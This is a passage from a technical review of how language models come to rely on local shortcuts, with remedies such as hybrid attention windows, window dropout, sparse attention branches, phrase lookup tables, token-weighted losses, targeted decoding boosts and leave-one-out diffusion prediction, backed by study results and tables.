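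Tie training doesn't require anyone to name the irrelevant features, as long as they vary between the tied responses, but someone must judge that the responses are equally good. Errors in that judgement can remove useful information. If a judge can't tell a correct proof from one with a subtle mistake and calls them a tie, training will push the model to ignore the mistake. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong forum post, one participant accepts that tie training can't overcome the limits of the judgement behind the ties, but says that it can still reduce reliance on cruder signs of quality. The researchers could build the ties in these experiments because they had designed the hotels and inserted the emojis themselves. Making reliable ties from ordinary preference data remains an open problem.

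## Giving local and long-range information separate routes

A model needs short-distance patterns for most of its predictions, so they can't be removed from ordinary text the way an actor's name can be removed from a film review. Another approach is to keep them and give distant information its own part of the network. Many recent language models have this kind of hybrid design, mainly to save computation. Some of their layers see only the most recent tokens, while others carry information from the whole text. But all the layers learn from the same loss, and the local layers can reduce it so much that the long-range layers have very little left to learn from.

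### Two components, one loss

To set its weights, an attention layer compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens it can access, then averages those tokens' values. Queries, keys and values are all vectors. Sliding-window attention does this for only a fixed number of the most recent tokens. Linear attention covers the whole text, but it doesn't store the keys and values one by one. Instead, it adds each token to two running totals:

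H ← H + φ(k)vᵀ  and  z ← z + φ(k)

Here k is the token's key, v is its value, and φ is a function that prepares keys and queries for comparison. For a query q, the layer returns φ(q)ᵀH / φ(q)ᵀz. The totals use the same amount of memory after 100 tokens as after 100,000.

The drawback is that similar keys interfere with each other. Suppose φ leaves its input unchanged, and two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the values 10 and 20. The query (1, 0) matches the first key exactly, so the answer should be 10. Linear attention weights the two values by 1 and 0.6 and returns 13.75. Ordinary attention exponentiates the similarities, which can make the weights much more uneven. If it multiplies the similarities by 10 first, it returns about 10.2.

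Suppose a text names a town and mentions it again 1,000 tokens later. A window of 2,048 tokens includes the first mention, so the model can copy the name and might give it a probability of 0.99. With a window of 128 tokens, the name has to come through the linear memory, and an untrained memory might leave the probability at 0.2. If p is the probability of the right token, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that token's score is −(1 − p). Every part of the network that affects the score gets its training signal through this derivative. Its magnitude is 0.8 with the short window and 0.01 with the long one, so the long window reduces the signal to the memory by a factor of 80.

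Dependencies longer than 2,048 tokens would still train the memory, but they are rare. The mentions at 1,000 tokens could have trained it much more, but they no longer do once the window handles them. Similarly, the edge lookup in the path-star task removed the easier steps of the backward trace.

### Longer windows, worse retrieval

In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) trained hybrid models that alternate sliding-window layers with layers of xLSTM, a form of linear attention that can learn to forget. Each model had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 150 billion tokens, mostly web pages and code, in sequences of about 16,000 tokens. The models differed only in window length, which was 128, 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens.

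The longest window gave the best perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on held-out code. Its perplexity was 2.523, compared with 2.551 for the shortest window, a difference in loss of only 0.011 nats per token. On a set of short reasoning, knowledge and coding tests, the model with the shortest window averaged 39.8% and the others averaged between 40.5% and 40.9%. An earlier study of such hybrids measured only perplexity and concluded that longer windows were better if enough compute was available.

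Retrieval gave the opposite result. Cabannes and colleagues used RULER, a benchmark in which models must find facts hidden in long irrelevant texts. On average across all text lengths and retrieval tasks, the model with the 128-token window found about 34% of the facts and the model with the 2,048-token window about 18%. On the simplest tasks with 131,000-token texts, models with shorter windows still found around 30%, while the model with the longest window found almost none. Like other long-range failures, this one did not show up in the average loss.

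Stacking layers makes the competition stronger than the window length suggests. A token can receive information from the edge of its window, and the token there may have received something from still further back in the layer below. The hybrids have 12 sliding-window layers, so windows of 2,048 tokens can in principle pass information across 24,576 tokens, which is more than a whole training sequence. Windows of 128 tokens reach only 1,536. (In practice, models are unlikely to use the full reach.)

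If the long-window hybrid had learned not to use its memory, it should perform like a model without one. Cabannes and colleagues tested this by training a model with only sliding-window layers of 2,048 tokens, and its retrieval scores were very similar to the hybrid's. With 128-token windows, the two models' scores were quite different.

Longer windows also reduced retrieval in models whose long-range layers used ordinary attention over the full text, so the weakness of linear attention doesn't fully explain the effect. Ordinary attention layers can retrieve a distant token precisely, but they still need training to do it.

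### Choosing the window at random

A short window trains the memory better, but the model then can't use a longer window at test time, because performance collapses when the window is longer than the one used in training. Cabannes and colleagues instead randomly chose a window of 128 or 2,048 tokens for each batch. With the short window, the model could get information from further back only through the memory. They used only the long window for the last 10% of training and for testing.

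They also trained models with 7 billion parameters. The short-task scores and retrieval scores are percentages:

| | Always 128 | Random | Always 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters: perplexity | 2.551 | 2.502 | 2.523 |
| Short tasks | 39.8 | 40.8 | 40.9 |
| Retrieval | about 34 | 34.6 | about 18 |
| 7 billion parameters: perplexity | 2.291 | 2.272 | 2.283 |
| Short tasks | 48.8 | 49.5 | 49.3 |
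| Retrieval | 34.8 | 37.9 | 29.5 |

Training with random windows kept nearly all the benefits of both fixed lengths. The model tested with a 2,048-token window could now retrieve distant facts, so the damage comes from always training with a long window, not from having one. More surprisingly, perplexity was better than with either fixed window. The model trained with the long window at every step evidently missed a solution with a lower loss. Similarly, the driving policies trained with extra weight on changes of action reached a lower unweighted error than ordinary cloning.

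Results depend on how often the short window is used. The smaller model used it half the time and the larger one three quarters of the time. With an even split and no final stage of long windows, the larger model retrieved 30.8%, barely better than with the long window throughout. Using only the long window at the end improved the short-task scores at both sizes but lowered the smaller model's retrieval by about two points.

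The evidence is weaker outside these retrieval tests. Cabannes and colleagues also ran LongBench, which covers long-document tasks such as summarisation and question answering, and BABILong, which scatters the facts needed for a small reasoning problem through the text of a book. With xLSTM as the memory, random windows were best on both. With Gated DeltaNet, another form of linear attention, random windows raised one kind of retrieval score from 28.8% to 40.9%. But always using the long window was better on LongBench (11.4 against 9.9) and BABILong (9.0 against 7.2). With either memory, always using the short window was worse than always using the long one on both benchmarks. All these scores are low, so they may mostly reflect how little models of this size can do with a long document, but they don't support a general rule that shorter windows make a model better at long texts.

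At 7 billion parameters, a model with only xLSTM layers retrieved 37.2%, about as much as the random-window hybrid and more than the hybrid that always used 128 tokens. At that size, then, adding a random window improved results on short tasks (49.5% against 48.2%) without reducing retrieval.

### Converted models that bypass their memory

Researchers can test whether a hybrid uses its memory by switching the memory off. Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) did this with converted models in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*. Training a linear-attention model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so developers sometimes convert a pretrained transformer instead. They replace its attention with a mixture of sliding-window and linear attention, then train it briefly to recover the lost performance.

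They examined a conversion method called LoLCATs on Mistral-7B and two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. In their own conversions, the window was 64 tokens and the linear part handled only the tokens before it. On six common question-answering benchmarks, where guessing gives about 33%, the original Mistral model averaged 68.3%. The converted model scored 65.5%, compared with 65.6% when the linear part was switched off and 34.8% when the window was switched off. Removing attention altogether gave 34.4%, so the linear part did almost nothing by itself. The converted model that the LoLCATs developers had published behaved the same way.

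The cause seems to be the training target in the first stage of conversion. LoLCATs trains the linear part so that the *combined* output of window and linear attention matches that of the original attention. The window supplies most of that output, which leaves only a small mismatch for the linear part to correct. After this stage, the linear part of Mistral scored 35.4% on its own. When Benfeghoul and colleagues trained it to match the original attention without the window, it scored about 47%. This stage doesn't involve predicting tokens, so the competition between the two parts doesn't depend on the next-token loss. It can arise whenever two parts are trained so that their sum matches one target and one part can match most of that target alone.

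They tried three remedies:

- Train the linear part alone, and add the window only when the model is in use.
- Train the linear part alone first, then fine-tune it briefly together with the window.
- Fine-tune both together, but randomly switch off the window in part of the training. In the best version for Mistral, the window was off 90% of the time in the first pass through the data, 75% in the second and 50% after that.

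These are the average scores, with both parts active and with only the window:

| | Mistral-7B, both | Window only | Llama-3-8B, both | Window only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hybrid conversion | 65.5 | 65.6 | 67.6 | 66.1 |
| Window added afterwards | 66.0 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 61.8 |
| Brief joint fine-tuning | 65.9 | 65.1 | 69.0 | 66.0 |
| Window dropout | 66.3 | 64.0 | 68.6 | 64.7 |

All three made the model depend more on its linear part, and the combined scores rose slightly. But joint training kept shifting the models back towards relying on the window. The linear part added 3.0 points to Llama's score after one pass of joint fine-tuning, but 1.7 after five. The dropout schedule also mattered. Mistral scored only 61.4% after five passes when the window was switched off half the time while being widened from 4 to 64 tokens.

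The linear part's contribution is harder to measure. With only the linear part, Llama scored 34.6%, almost the same as with no attention, yet switching the linear part off in the model with the added window lowered the score by six points. Some of that drop may come from putting the network into an unfamiliar state. A bigger problem is that many of the benchmark texts are short. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to in a sentence or two, Mistral scored 69.9% with or without the linear part, presumably because the texts fit inside the window. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a longer passage, the linear part raised the score from 51.2% to 70.6%.

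Benfeghoul and colleagues conclude that the standard hybrids consistently do worse than all their remedies. That is true of their own Mistral and Llama-3 conversions, at least for the versions in the table. But the published LoLCATs conversion of Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.1%, while adding the window afterwards reached at most 68.8% on the same base model. The training also differed, so this isn't evidence against the remedy itself. Evidently, though, a model that hardly uses its linear part can do well on these tests. None of the experiments tested long texts, which are the reason for having the linear part.

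### Is the long-term memory worth having?

If converted models make little use of their linear attention, it might be simpler to leave it out. In *SLIDING-WINDOW BEATS LINEAR ATTENTION*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) took ordinary pretrained models and, without further training, restricted each token's attention to the first four tokens of the text and a window of recent ones. The first four matter because transformers learn to direct spare attention there, and performance collapses when later tokens can't attend to them. Earlier comparisons had mostly used windows without these tokens, which made linear attention look better than it should have.

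With room for 64 tokens in total, the restricted models kept about 99% of the original models' average score on the same six benchmarks. The best linear conversion method also kept about 99%, after training on hundreds of millions of tokens, and LoLCATs kept 97.5%. These benchmarks need so little memory that the scores barely measure it. With the same 64-token limit, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved none of a set of school maths problems that came with five worked examples, while the unrestricted model solved 75.6%.

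Larger windows make a stronger case. These are scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a 512-token window and with the better of two linear conversions on each test:

| | Full attention | Window of 512 | Best linear conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 75.6 | 41.7 | 29.6 |
| RULER | 98.6 | 22.7 | 10.9 |
| LongBench | 36.5 | 17.2 | 10.5 |
| BABILong, 8,000 tokens | 62.2 | 43.6 | 48.4 |

The 512-token window had the best overall long-text average among the fixed-memory methods for all five base models. It was beaten on some individual tests, including BABILong here and LongBench on a 32-billion-parameter model, where it scored 17.4 and a linear conversion scored 27.3. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues' advice to use the window seems sound for a developer with an existing model and little money for training.

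The title doesn't apply to long-term memory in general, because the window beat only linear memories that brief conversion had failed to train. On RULER, the window and the linear conversions both score far below full attention, so the window doesn't replace the ability to remember. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues say that linear attention needs training from scratch, or much longer conversion, to show its benefits. They didn't test models that had either full-attention layers or a linear memory from the start.

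Results look better for models trained with linear attention from the start. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) makes a fairly direct comparison between two hybrids that each used full attention in one layer out of four. The other layers used a 128-token window in one model and Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, in the other. After training on 480 billion tokens, the Gated DeltaNet model averaged 53.8% on nine general benchmarks and the window model 51.2%. The largest difference was in mathematics, with 54.0% against 45.5% on one benchmark, while the window model did better on one of the two coding benchmarks. The comparison shows that linear attention can be more useful than a short window when it is properly trained, though it doesn't test long-range retrieval, which the full-attention layers could handle in both models.

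### Separate keys and values

Random windows and window dropout suppress local information during part of training, so the rest of the network has to predict without it. Another approach keeps local information available throughout training but uses separate parameters to process it. DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention does this inside each attention layer. In *Native Sparse Attention*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025) give the reason that local patterns usually adapt faster and can dominate learning.

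Each layer has three branches. One summarises the text in overlapping blocks of 32 tokens and attends to the summaries. Another uses the scores from those summaries to pick 16 blocks of 64 tokens and reads them in full. The last attends to the most recent 512 tokens. The layer's output is a weighted sum,

output = Σ g · Attention(q, K, V)

with one term for each branch. The weight g lies between 0 and 1, and a small network computes it from the current token's representation. All the branches use the same query q, but each has its own keys K and values V.

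Separate keys stop the window's gradients from changing how the long-range branches represent their tokens. If the branches shared keys, the many predictions that depend on neighbouring words would shape the same vectors that the model needs to find a distant passage. The separation is incomplete, because the branch that reads selected blocks always includes the two most recent ones.

Yuan and colleagues trained a model that reads only a fraction of the text at each step, and an equivalent model with full attention. The first model has 27 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. It scored higher than the full-attention model on LongBench (an average of 0.469 against 0.437) and slightly higher on general benchmarks (0.456 against 0.443). It also found a hidden sentence at every position in texts of 64,000 tokens. These are good results for a model that reads so little of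 the text at each step, but the whole design changed at once, so we can't tell how much the separate keys and values contributed.

Separate parameters may not be enough. They prevent the gradients from interfering, but the branches still share one loss. If the window gives the right token a probability of 0.99, the long-range branches get the same weak signal as before, whichever keys they use. Hiding the window restores the signal. Keeping the window short also helps, because more predictions then require information from outside it.

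### Looking up short phrases

A separate local route can also be much simpler than attention. In a phrase such as "Alexander the Great", the last word follows from the two before it, and the whole phrase has a fixed meaning. An ordinary transformer has no lookup table for such phrases, so it has to assemble the meaning over several layers. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents Engram, a component that adds such a table.

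Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%. At each position, it then uses the last two tokens and the last three tokens as separate keys. There are still about 10¹⁵ possible sequences of three tokens, far too many to give each its own row in a table, so Engram uses hash functions, which are fixed calculations that turn any sequence into a row number. Unrelated sequences sometimes get the same row. Engram therefore uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table, because two sequences are very unlikely to share a row in all eight. It then joins the 16 rows into one long vector.

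This vector is the same wherever the phrase occurs. After "The keys to the cabinet", Engram looks up "the cabinet" and "to the cabinet" and would get exactly the same result if the sentence began with "The key". The model therefore needs a way to use the entry only when it suits the context. Engram computes a gate

α = σ(h · k / √d)

where h is the network's current representation of the position, k is a key computed from the table entry, d is the length of both vectors, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Both vectors are normalised first. The layers before Engram have already mixed information from the rest of the text into h, so α can depend on distant words even though the table entry can't. Engram multiplies the entry by α before adding it to the network. In the model described below, d is 2,560. Leaving aside learned scale factors, a cosine similarity of 0.05 between the vectors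 gives a gate of 0.93, and −0.05 gives 0.07, so even slight agreement or disagreement has a large effect. In examples from the trained model, the gate opened widely at the ends of names and set phrases, including "the Milky Way" and "By the way".

Cheng and colleagues compared their model with a baseline unusually carefully. Both models were mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks and run only a few of them for each token. Both had 26.7 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. To make room for 5.7 billion parameters of tables in their model, Cheng and colleagues cut its selectable experts from 72 to 55. Both models then had the same further training on texts of about 32,000 tokens.

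Engram improved the average loss slightly, and a model with a lower loss might be better at everything. Cheng and colleagues therefore also took an Engram model from an earlier point in pretraining, after 46,000 steps, when its loss equalled that of the baseline after 50,000. These are the RULER scores at 32,000 tokens:

| | Baseline | Engram, equal loss | Engram, equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
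| One hidden fact | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.3 |
| One fact among similar ones | 88.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Several values for one key | 92.7 | 95.5 | 96.5 |
| Several questions at once | 84.2 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Following chains of variables | 77.0 | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| Finding the most frequent words | 73.0 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| Question answering | 34.5 | 37.5 | 40.5 |

The large gains at equal loss are the most interesting result, because lower average loss can't explain them. The small differences are less reliable, since an even earlier Engram model, after 41,000 steps, scored 44.0 on question answering, higher than either later one.

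Cheng and colleagues propose that the tables handle local patterns and free attention for distant context. When they switched the tables off after training, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual knowledge but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. That fits a division of labour in which attention handles the text at hand. But they also found that the fifth layer of the Engram model resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the baseline, which suggests that the tables replace several layers of processing. This extra effective depth might equally explain the better retrieval, especially on multi-step tasks such as following chains of variables.

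Engram and a longer window both strengthen the local route, but only the longer window harms retrieval, probably because of what each can predict. A table entry in Engram depends on at most three tokens, and a long-range component would have learned almost nothing from predictions that need so few. A window of 2,048 tokens also covers dependencies of hundreds of tokens, which a long-range memory could have been trained on.

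The Qwen Team tested similar tables in its own models. With total parameters fixed, replacing experts with tables lowered the loss from 1.202 to 1.197 when the tables took up a quarter of the budget. But downstream benchmarks showed no clear improvement, and the multilingual score fell from 58.3% to 56.2%. Cheng and colleagues, also with a fixed total, had reported gains of several points on many benchmarks. Training length may explain the difference. The Qwen experiments used 300 tokens per active parameter and the Engram comparison about 69, so the Qwen baselines had more time to learn common phrases without a table.

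Tables were more useful when the Qwen Team added them while keeping all the experts, which raised the average over nine benchmarks from 45.4% to 47.9%. Such tables need little computation and can be stored in ordinary computer memory instead of on the accelerator. The finished model has 51 billion parameters in them. Making the tables even larger kept lowering the loss, but most benchmark scores stopped improving. These experiments measured loss and general ability, not retrieval from long texts, so they did not test Engram's most striking result.

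## Weighting training and decoding towards distant context

Few tokens need distant context, so a model can get most of those tokens wrong and still have a low average loss. One response is to give them more weight, either in the training loss or when the model generates text, without changing the architecture. This first requires a way to identify them.

The usual test has a model predict each token twice, once from the full context and once from only the most recent part of it. If p_full and p_short are the two probabilities of the token, the difference

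log p_full − log p_short

measures how much the distant text helped. (If these were the true probabilities, the average difference would be the conditional mutual information between the next token and the distant text, given the recent text.)

Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, give an example from the novel *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, in which the character Melquíades is mentioned again after a gap of about 10,000 tokens. The loss on "Mel", the first token of the name, is 4.84 nats with 8,000 tokens of context, which excludes the earlier mentions, and 3.76 nats with 32,000 tokens, which includes them.

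### Weights for the training loss

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, multiply each token's loss by the ratio p_full / p_short, up to a maximum of 5. Their short context is the last 4,096 tokens. Helm and colleagues use the absolute value of the log difference and rescale it so that the weights average 1. This table applies both formulas, before any rescaling, to some tokens from the phrase "inspired by the prints in one of Melquíades' books":

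| Token | Loss, short context | Loss, long context | Ratio | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel | 4.84 | 3.76 | 2.94 | 1.08 |
| inspired | 8.49 | 8.75 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| one | 4.40 | 4.54 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| ades | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Both formulas favour "Mel". They differ on "ades", which is easy to guess once the rest of the name is there: the ratio leaves its weight at about 1, while the absolute difference reduces it to almost nothing. They also differ on "inspired", which the short context predicts slightly better. Helm and colleagues want extra weight on such tokens because a model that does worse with more context presumably still has something to learn there. (The line between "inspired" and "one", which they class as simply hard to predict, looks thin.)

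Fang and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts of about 32,000 tokens. After 200 steps, the scores with the ordinary loss and then with the weighted loss were:

| Model and training text | LongBench | Recalling a numbered line | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, books | 26.9 → 28.2 | 24 → 46 | 42.7 → 49.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, scientific papers | 23.8 → 25.0 | 14 → 16 | 51.9 → 58.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, scientific papers | 28.2 → 28.9 | 14 → 18 | 52.3 → 62.5 |
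| Mistral-7B, scientific papers | 28.4 → 31.1 | 12 → 26 | 42.9 → 43.5 |

The gains are largest on the artificial retrieval tasks and small on the more realistic LongBench. The second prediction also adds about 80% to the compute needed for training, so a fairer comparison gives the ordinary loss twice as many steps. Across three set-ups with Llama-2-7B, the weighted loss at 100 steps did better than the ordinary loss at 200 in 7 of 9 comparisons, but at 50 steps it did better than the ordinary loss at 100 in only 2 of 9. The weights seem to be worth the extra compute once ordinary training has mostly stopped improving, as it had by 100 steps.

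Helm and colleagues extended the context of Llama-3-8B from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by training on books. They tried two scorers for the short context, the original model and the model in training. They also either trained on only the highest-scoring tokens or gave every token a graded weight, mixed with an equal one. MMLU, a general-knowledge test with short questions, shows whether the model lost any of its older abilities:

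| Weights | MMLU | LongBench | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63.4 | 44.4 | 89.9 |
| Model in training, top 20% of tokens | 60.2 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Model in training, graded | 62.9 | 45.1 | 90.1 |
| Original model, top 40% of tokens | 63.7 | 45.1 | 90.4 |
| Original model, graded | 63.1 | 43.9 | 90.3 |

The best LongBench score came with a loss of three points on MMLU. The long and short contexts are identical for the first 8,000 tokens of each text, so when the model in training is its own scorer, those tokens all score zero and the model never trains on them. Using the original model as the scorer avoids this, because the two models make different predictions even from the same context. When Helm and colleagues stretched another model's context 16-fold, the original model was a poor scorer, perhaps because the two models had become too different. A scorer with only a billion parameters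 worked about as well as the original Llama.

When Helm and colleagues trained only on tokens that distant context made easier to predict, the RULER score fell to 85.3, well below the score with equal weights. Nearly all text gets slightly easier to predict as context grows, so this rule also selects many tokens with tiny gains. The score recovered to 90.3 when they selected only tokens whose probability had at least doubled and filled the remaining places at random.

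Any such weighting reduces accuracy, at least in principle. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are best with unlimited data, because the loss is lowest at the true probabilities only when the weights are equal. Suppose a name really comes next 40% of the time, but the recent text alone gives it a probability of 5%. The ratio is 8, which the cap reduces to 5. If there is only one alternative, its probability falls from 95% to 60%, a ratio of 0.63. With these weights held fixed, the loss is lowest when the model gives the name a probability of 84%. A model fine-tuned for 200 steps is unlikely to reach 84%, but the weights push it towards overconfidence.

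The method also depends on the model's existing ability. If the model can't predict a token from either context, the ratio is close to 1, even if a better model would predict it from text thousands of tokens back. So the weights mostly strengthen long-range dependencies that the model has already begun to use. Helm and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for the early stages of training from scratch because it needs a scorer that is already good.

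The same comparison between full and short context can select tokens for evaluating a model. Fang and colleagues used a large model to pick tokens whose log-probability rose by more than 2 with the full context, and computed perplexity on those alone. Across models, this measure had a correlation of −0.97 with LongBench scores, compared with −0.11 for ordinary perplexity. The measure loses this advantage on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares measures of how well different styles of written-out reasoning work, and found a correlation of 0.60 to 0.62 for this approach and 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The reasoning fitted inside the short window, so the full context added little distant text.

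### Weighting the prediction where two rules differ

If developers know where a shortcut fails, they can put the weight there directly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained small transformers on number sequences that follow fixed rules. In one of them, each number is the sum of the previous three:

1, 2, 3, 6, 11, 20, 37, …

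(The sums wrap round at 127.) In symbols, qₜ = qₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₂ + qₜ₋₃. Subtracting the same equation one step earlier leaves only two terms:

qₜ = 2qₜ₋₁ − qₜ₋₄

So 37 is 2 × 20 − 3. This shortcut is exactly right wherever it applies, and it needs one number fewer than the other rule. But it reaches one step further back, so it can't produce the 6, which has only three numbers before it.

The transformers readily learned such shortcuts but struggled to learn the original rule, because a failure on the first prediction adds little to a loss summed over the whole sequence. When the shortcut missed five or seven early predictions, models learned it first and the original rule later. When it missed nine or more, they tended to learn the original rule directly.

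Chen and colleagues then multiplied the loss on the first prediction by 40. This suppressed the shortcut, and the pattern of accuracy fitted the original rule at every position. But the transformers learned more slowly at later positions, where the two-term formula would have been easier. Extra weight on changes of action helped driving policies in a similar way.

### Correcting predictions during generation

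The comparison of contexts can also change the output of a finished model. A method called context-aware decoding replaces the probability of each possible next token t with

p_new(t) ∝ p_full(t)^(1+α) · p_short(t)^(−α)

and rescales the results to add up to one. With α = 0 nothing changes, and a larger α favours tokens that gained more from the distant text. Take the name from the earlier example, with a probability of 0.40 from the full context and 0.05 from the short one, and a single alternative with 0.60 and 0.95. For α = 0.5, the name gets 0.40^1.5 × 0.05^(−0.5) = 1.13 and the alternative 0.48, so the name's probability rises to about 0.70. (With α = 1, the formula gives what the training weights of Fang and colleagues would lead to without their cap, if they stayed fixed.)

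This correction applies to every token, including those that the recent text was enough to predict. It can also exaggerate changes in very small probabilities. Suppose adding the distant context raises an unlikely word's probability from one in a million to 1%, while the obvious next word stays at 90%. With α = 0.5, the correction raises the unlikely word to about 50%.

Vakilian and colleagues, whose minimal context length measured how little text most predictions need, therefore correct only some predictions. Before comparing the two distributions, they keep only the most probable tokens that together reach 90%. They then proceed in three steps:

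1. Compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predictions from the last 32 tokens and from the full context. If it is 0.1225 or less, leave the prediction alone.
2. Otherwise, select the tokens whose probability is more than 0.05 higher with the full context.
3. Multiply the probabilities of the selected tokens by a constant, and rescale.

In the example with the name, the distance is about 0.4 and the name's probability rises by far more than 0.05, so it gets the boost. With a constant of 3, the name's probability would rise from 0.40 to 0.67. The unlikely word gains only 0.01, so it gets no boost.

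The first step detects tokens that need long context without using the actual next token. To check it, Vakilian and colleagues labelled tokens in government reports with a test that does use the next token. At a threshold of 0.55, the detector flagged 95% of the tokens that needed long context and 11% of the others. Because tokens that need long context are rare, only about 30% of the flagged tokens needed it. The decoding method uses a much lower threshold, which flags even more tokens, so the second step has to prevent most of the harm from false alarms.

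They tested that step on passages whose last word a model has to predict. When they selected tokens by the rise in probability, with a threshold of 0.06, the right word was the most probable of the selected tokens in 65.5% of passages, and only wrong words were selected in 12.8%. When they selected by the logarithm of the ratio, with a threshold of 1, these figures were 57.7% and 22.1%.

The main test was question answering, with answers scored by F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. These are the averages for LLaMA-3-8B:

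| | Unmodified | Uniform correction | Targeted boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 24.0 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 29.2 | 27.7 | 33.1 |
| MultiFieldQA (mixed documents) | 19.9 | 18.8 | 21.9 |

Across all the models and datasets, the targeted method beat the unmodified model in all 11 comparisons and beat the uniform correction in 10. The exception was NarrativeQA on this model. The uniform correction beat the unmodified model in 6 comparisons, including all four on NarrativeQA. It did much worse at summarising news, where it lowered LLaMA-3-8B's F1 from 18.4 to 12.0, while the targeted method raised it to 20.7. All these uniform results use α = 0.5, though, and a smaller value might have done less damage.

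Some of the targeted method's gain may have little to do with distant context. Each model wrote five answers per question by random sampling, and the table shows their average score. A method that made the model produce its most probable answer more often could raise that average. On HotpotQA, the score of the best of the five answers fell slightly for three of the four models, from 56.3 to 55.6 for LLaMA-3-8B, which fits this explanation. On NarrativeQA, the best answer improved for every model, so the boost seems to have produced answers that the models wouldn't otherwise have given. Comparing the method with always choosing the most probable token would help to separate the two effects.

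The short-context prediction takes about 40 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. For texts of 6,000 tokens, Vakilian and colleagues put the overhead at 6–8% of a normal pass over the whole text. But most systems store earlier computations and process only the newest token at each step, so the relative overhead of generating a long answer would probably be much higher.

### Predicting a token without its own noisy copy

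In some diffusion models, the easiest local evidence to use is at the position of the token being predicted. These models represent each token as a vector. In training, they receive a noisy copy of every vector in the text and learn to recover the original tokens. A model can often do this without using the surrounding text, by finding the token whose vector is closest to the noisy copy. Masked diffusion models can't use this shortcut because a mask reveals nothing about the token it replaces, but they still favour nearby text.

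*Learning from Context* (Wald, 2026) studies leave-one-out prediction, where the model predicts each token from the noisy copies of all the other tokens. A small task shows why this might help. The data are four-digit binary strings with an even number of ones, so any three digits determine the fourth. Halfway through the denoising process, each digit can be read correctly from its own noisy copy alone 99.9% of the time. After 250 training updates, an ordinary model had a loss of 0.0876, the same as a model given only the noisy copy of the digit it was predicting. About half of the strings each model generated had an odd number of ones, the proportion expected from independent coin flips.

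The leave-one-out model had a higher loss (0.1677) because it had less information, but none of its strings broke the rule. The ordinary model caught up by 3,000 updates, so in this task the restriction only affected how fast the model learned.

The evidence at the position is still useful, and one can add it back afterwards. Let q(a) be the leave-one-out probability of token a, and let ℓ(x | a) be the likelihood of the noisy copy x if the token is a. Because the noise is independent at each position, Bayes' rule gives the full prediction:

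p(a) ∝ q(a) · ℓ(x | a)

Suppose the words around a verb give "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" 0.1, while the noisy copy is 20 times as likely under "is" as under "are". Multiplying the probabilities by these relative likelihoods gives a ratio of 0.9 to 2, so "is" gets 69%. The likelihood follows from the known noise process, so this step doesn't require running the network again.

Wald's generator moves each vector gradually towards its predicted token and occasionally resets it to that token's exact vector. Wald proved that the resets can use the leave-one-out probabilities, which omit the local evidence, without changing the distribution of noisy texts at any moment, provided the gradual movement uses the recombined probabilities. The proof assumes exact probabilities. In practice, using leave-one-out probabilities for both often worked better. On short news texts, the best scores on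 MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing, were 0.90 with leave-one-out predictions throughout, 0.76 with recombination, and 0.20 for the ordinary model.

The gap between 0.90 and 0.20 overstates the benefit, because all three models used an unusual form of attention. In ordinary attention, even if a position is hidden from itself, information from its noisy copy can reach a neighbour in one layer and return in the next. Wald prevents this by having every layer attend to fixed representations of the separate noisy copies. That restriction hurts performance, and an ordinary diffusion model with standard attention reached 0.47.

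Another experiment replaced the noisy copy of one token with that of a wrong token halfway through the process, then let generation continue. The ordinary model ended up with the wrong token 99.7% of the time. The leave-one-out model kept it in only 6% of cases and recovered the original in 31%. But it also changed many tokens that were right to begin with: without any replacement, it ended with the original token 51% of the time, compared with 100% for the ordinary model. (Some of its changes may have been to other words that fit.)

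In a version of the agreement test, Wald also changed "the key near the cabinets" to "the keys near the cabinets" without changing the noisy copy of the verb. The leave-one-out model switched its preferred verb form more often than the ordinary model, but it did worse as the sentences became longer and harder. This is to be expected, because the method removes the evidence at the verb's own position but leaves "cabinets" in the input.

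Results on molecules were mixed. In a version of the generator where each part stays fixed after its first reset, leave-one-out predictions raised the share of valid, connected molecules from 48% to 71%. In a version without resets, they lowered it from 50% to 20%, and recombination raised it to 54%. The language results come from one training run per model on 128-token texts, so they provide little evidence about longer documents.

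### Contrastive objectives and two more shortcuts

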